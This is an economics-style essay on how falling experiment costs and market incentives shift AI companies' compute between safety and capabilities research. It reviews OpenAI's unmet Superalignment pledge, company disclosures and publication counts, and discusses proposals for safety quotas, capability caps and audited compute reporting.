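In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power was worth using in more places. How much use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is e, use rises by a factor of 10^e. At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers use 3.2 times as much and spend about a third of what they did. At 1.5, they use 32 times as much and spend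 3.2 times as much.

Suppose safety research gets 5 per cent of a company's research compute and capabilities research gets the other 95 per cent. Experiments then become ten times cheaper, the total budget stays the same, and safety's share falls to 1 per cent. The number of experiments changes by these factors:

safety: 10 × 1/5 = 2

capabilities: 10 × 99/95 ≈ 10.4.

The safety team runs twice as many experiments as before, while capabilities researchers run about ten times as many.

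This can happen without anyone deciding to cut safety. Demand elasticities of 0.3 in safety and 1.02 in capabilities produce these figures. A safety team's elasticity might be that low because its staff can read at most twice as many transcripts as before. The team would then gain little from keeping the chips it gave up. A falling share is more worrying when the team has good experiments waiting and managers refuse to run them.

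Safety's loss of compute share may also matter less than it seems. In the earlier example, experiments made up 20 per cent of costs in safety and 70 per cent in capabilities, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If staff numbers stay the same, s/c falls by 78 per cent when safety's share of compute drops from 5 to 1 per cent. But it falls by 68 per cent even if the share stays at 5 per cent, because capabilities research depends more on experiments.

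AI companies' use of computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, about fourfold growth a year. Chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If lower prices alone explained the growth, demand would need a price elasticity above 5. Rising revenue and more useful models are a likelier explanation for most of it.

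The companies' demand can also make experiments more expensive for everyone else. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a rented chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A rise of that size would raise the price of an hour from $2.50 to $3.25, so a university with a fixed grant could buy 23 per cent fewer hours.

### How prices and markets steer research

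In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu offers a theory of why inventors improve some technologies rather than others. Inventors pursue profit, which depends on price and market size. An improvement to something scarce and expensive earns more per unit, while an improvement to something widely used sells more units. These forces often conflict, because scarce things tend to have small markets. Market size matters more when two products are close substitutes, so research goes to the more abundant one. Price matters more when they are complements, so research goes to the scarcer one.

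In a 2012 paper on clean and dirty energy, Acemoglu and three co-authors added the effect of existing knowledge, because researchers get further when they start from a more advanced technology. A simplified version for AI is

profit from safety research / profit from capabilities research = (P_s/P_c) × (M_s/M_c) × (R_s/R_c),

where P is the price that an improvement earns, M is the size of its market, and R is how much improvement a dollar of research buys.

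In the example above, with the same staff and no change in safety's share, cheap experiments cut both R_s/R_c and the relative profit from safety research by about two thirds. That gives companies a reason to move money towards capabilities. To offset this, the price or the market for safety would have to grow about 3.2-fold relative to capabilities.

Such a rise is possible because many customers will pay more for reliability as agents become more capable. A business won't let an agent manage its files, for example, if the agent sometimes deletes them. But customers pay only for protection from faults they know and care about. A company that makes a rare catastrophe less likely mostly benefits people who will never buy its products, so it has too little financial incentive to do so. Car makers had a similar problem until outsiders published crash ratings.

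Research can respond strongly to demand. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that a 1 per cent increase in the potential American market for a type of drug, caused by population changes, led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs of that type. If AI companies respond similarly, a rating or law that makes buyers care about safety could redirect a lot of research.

The 2012 paper also found that temporary research subsidies, combined with a carbon tax, could permanently redirect energy research, because private researchers prefer to work on clean technology once it has caught up. This result depends on clean energy being a good substitute for dirty energy. Safety research does not replace capabilities research in that way, so it may need support for much longer.

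### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing for safety. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this problem over four years.

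The words "secured to date" limited the promise to computing that OpenAI already had, or had arranged to get, in mid-2023. With Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2023 as a rough guide, a fifth of OpenAI's chips would have been equivalent to 20,000 H100s. OpenAI's supply then grew so fast that this amount was 1.2 per cent of the total by the end of 2025. The promised amount would be larger if "secured" included contracts for chips that had not yet arrived.

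In May 2024 Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which six people familiar with the team's work said the team never got anything close to the promised amount. It received computing power through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. One of the six said OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

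The six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever supported the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of computing from the start. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation, which reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing, on its oldest hardware.

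The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that Anthropic's nine agents later worked on. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members, about 25 people, to other groups. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones.

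A separate safety team may not be the best arrangement. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes made a case for moving OpenAI's safety researchers into the wider research division, while accepting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may get access to models more easily if they work alongside the people training them. But once the groups share a budget, it is even harder for outsiders to tell how much goes to safety.

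Later that summer, Senator Brian Schatz (2024) and four colleagues asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the company replied that it would do so over several years. In a post reproduced by NDTV (2024), Altman wrote that the 20 per cent was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

The 2023 announcement partly supports that reading, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also said that the compute was for aligning superintelligence, and that the new team's work was in addition to existing work to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Counting that existing work would make the promise much easier to keep. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfil the pledge, but outsiders can't check unless OpenAI publishes a count and defines what it includes.

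### What companies disclose now

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute.

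One week may not be typical, since a large training run could lower the safety share. Anthropic also decided what counted as safety. Its figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 per cent, which was a share of all the computing the company had secured, including the computing used to serve customers. If Anthropic used half of its computing for research and development, safety would have received about 3 per cent of the total.

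Even a small share of Anthropic's computing budget would pay for many audits. If half of the nearly $10 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to research and development, 6 per cent of that half would be about $300 million, enough for more than a million full Petri audits at $220 each. Anthropic's safety researchers are therefore unlikely to lack computing for simple audits, though they may not have enough to train large models.

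Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these. In October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and argues that the filing plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Each percentage point of those commitments is worth about $8 billion.

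OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. These figures help Epoch AI estimate how much computing each company has, but they don't show how much its safety researchers get. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, mainly describe tests and their results.

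The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes a safety index that grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness. In the December 2025 edition, the best grade among eight companies was a C+. A company could improve its grade by adopting better policies, without giving its safety researchers any more compute.

### Counting publications

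A lab's publications are easier to count than its chips. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke used these probabilities to estimate how the safety share of each company's publications had changed over time.

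Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, while OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023. However, the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and a blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers.

Readers raised more serious problems in the online discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*. The count missed posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment blog, and Finke agreed to include them in a later version. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller. The main objection was that companies rarely publish the research that most improves their leading models, so public sources can't show what fraction of their work is on safety.

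The count could be misleading. Suppose a company completes 30 safety projects and 70 capabilities projects in a year. If it publishes 20 of the safety projects and 10 of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 67 per cent of its published work. If it instead publishes 30 of the capabilities projects, that share drops to 40 per cent, even though safety is still 30 per cent of its work. Anthropic's decline could have a similar cause, and Finke suggests that its product teams may simply have become more vocal.

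### Proposals to fix the share

The most prominent call for a fixed share is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

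If a company that now gives safety 6 per cent of its research compute raised that share to a third, the safety team would get 5.6 times as much compute and capabilities researchers would lose 29 per cent of theirs. In the earlier example, with staff unchanged, safety output would rise by about 41 per cent and capabilities output would fall by 21 per cent, so s/c would rise 1.8-fold. Bengio and colleagues meant a third of the whole budget, though, which would also pay for more safety researchers.

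A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would instead limit the computing used for capabilities research. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the paper's hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of all computing, and most of the freed chips go to serving customers. Research with little effect on capabilities rises from 4 to 11 per cent of all computing. Its share of research computing rises from about 6 to about 37 per cent, slightly more than the share Bengio and colleagues asked for.

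Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to make it safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on stronger measures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all limits on AI research depend on audited reporting of how companies allocate compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

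Extra compute for safety research can come from serving customers as well as from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among all three. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. If those models would be valuable enough to customers, they lose less by giving up some of their current service than by waiting. If not, the company should take compute from capabilities research as well.

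In Gan's main calculation, taking computing from customers early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule that also takes computing from capabilities research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. This suggests that safety could gain a lot without taking computing from capabilities research, but the result depends on an assumed link between safety computing and danger that nobody has measured.

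Companies could also give safety researchers early access to new models. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each one doubles a team's output compared with the previous one. If safety researchers get each model immediately and capabilities researchers wait two months, capabilities output over the six months is a sixth lower than with immediate access, and s/c is 20 per cent higher. An auditor would still need records of who used which model. Dean and Larsen suggest that their logs could be used to verify similar delays before a company uses a new model for its own research.

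### Public and donated computing

Governments and donors can pay for computing for researchers outside the AI companies. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of computing.

At $2.50 an hour, that computing would come to about 2.6 million H100-hours, or 300 chips running for a year. It would cover more than 700 sets of experiments as large as the original set in *No Safe Dose*. But 300 chips are less than 0.02 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The fund can support many academic studies, but it can't pay for tests of whether their results hold for the largest models.

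Public compute helps safety research in particular only if someone reserves it for that purpose. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, serves researchers in many fields, and some of them will use it to make AI more capable.

Donations from AI companies tend to be small. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 of free use of its models, which would pay for four to nine full Petri audits at Opus 4.7's prices. Researchers who rely on these donations also depend on the goodwill of the company they study. Public money can give them more independence, but only the company can let them test a model before its release.

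### The case against quotas

A quota sets how much computing a company must use for safety, even if its researchers can't use it well. If safety's share of computing rose from 6 per cent to a third and the number of staff stayed the same, safety output would rise only 1.7-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even with equal weights on experiments and labour. The team might run large, uninformative experiments to meet the target. A quota on spending rather than computing would avoid some of this waste, because the company could hire people first.

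Another objection is that a company would have to choose the share before knowing how useful safety research will be. Gan finds that committing early to a constant share has little downside in the model, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception matters because much of today's safety work, such as training models to follow instructions, also makes models more capable.

This overlap also makes relabelling easy. A company at 6 per cent could reach a third without reallocating any compute if it reclassified 27 percentage points' worth of capabilities research as safety. A manager could honestly describe much of that research as making models more reliable. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so the company could also point to better safety results.

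Dean and Larsen try to prevent relabelling by counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities research than exempt real capabilities research from the limit. They accept that no definition can perfectly predict what will speed up AI progress. A strict definition also discourages useful work that serves both purposes, such as detecting reward hacking.

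Auditors could catch some relabelling with random checks. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from the category that supposedly has little effect on capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that category's computing were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the company's description. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that safety-type research receives in their example. Such an audit could enforce a cap on capabilities much more reliably than it could confirm a small safety quota.

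A company that takes a third of its research compute away from capabilities may also fall behind rivals that don't. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to bring in outside evaluators on its own but wants other measures for slowing AI development to apply across the industry. A quota on every large developer would remove most of this disadvantage, though companies that followed it could still fall behind rivals in countries that refused to adopt it.

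A company could instead give safety researchers first claim on a reserve of chips and lend out whatever they don't need. This would have addressed the complaint from Kahn's sources that OpenAI managers turned down specific requests. It would also waste less computing than a quota, since nobody would have to invent experiments to use up a quota. To show that safety researchers really did get priority, the company could publish how many requests it received and how many it refused.
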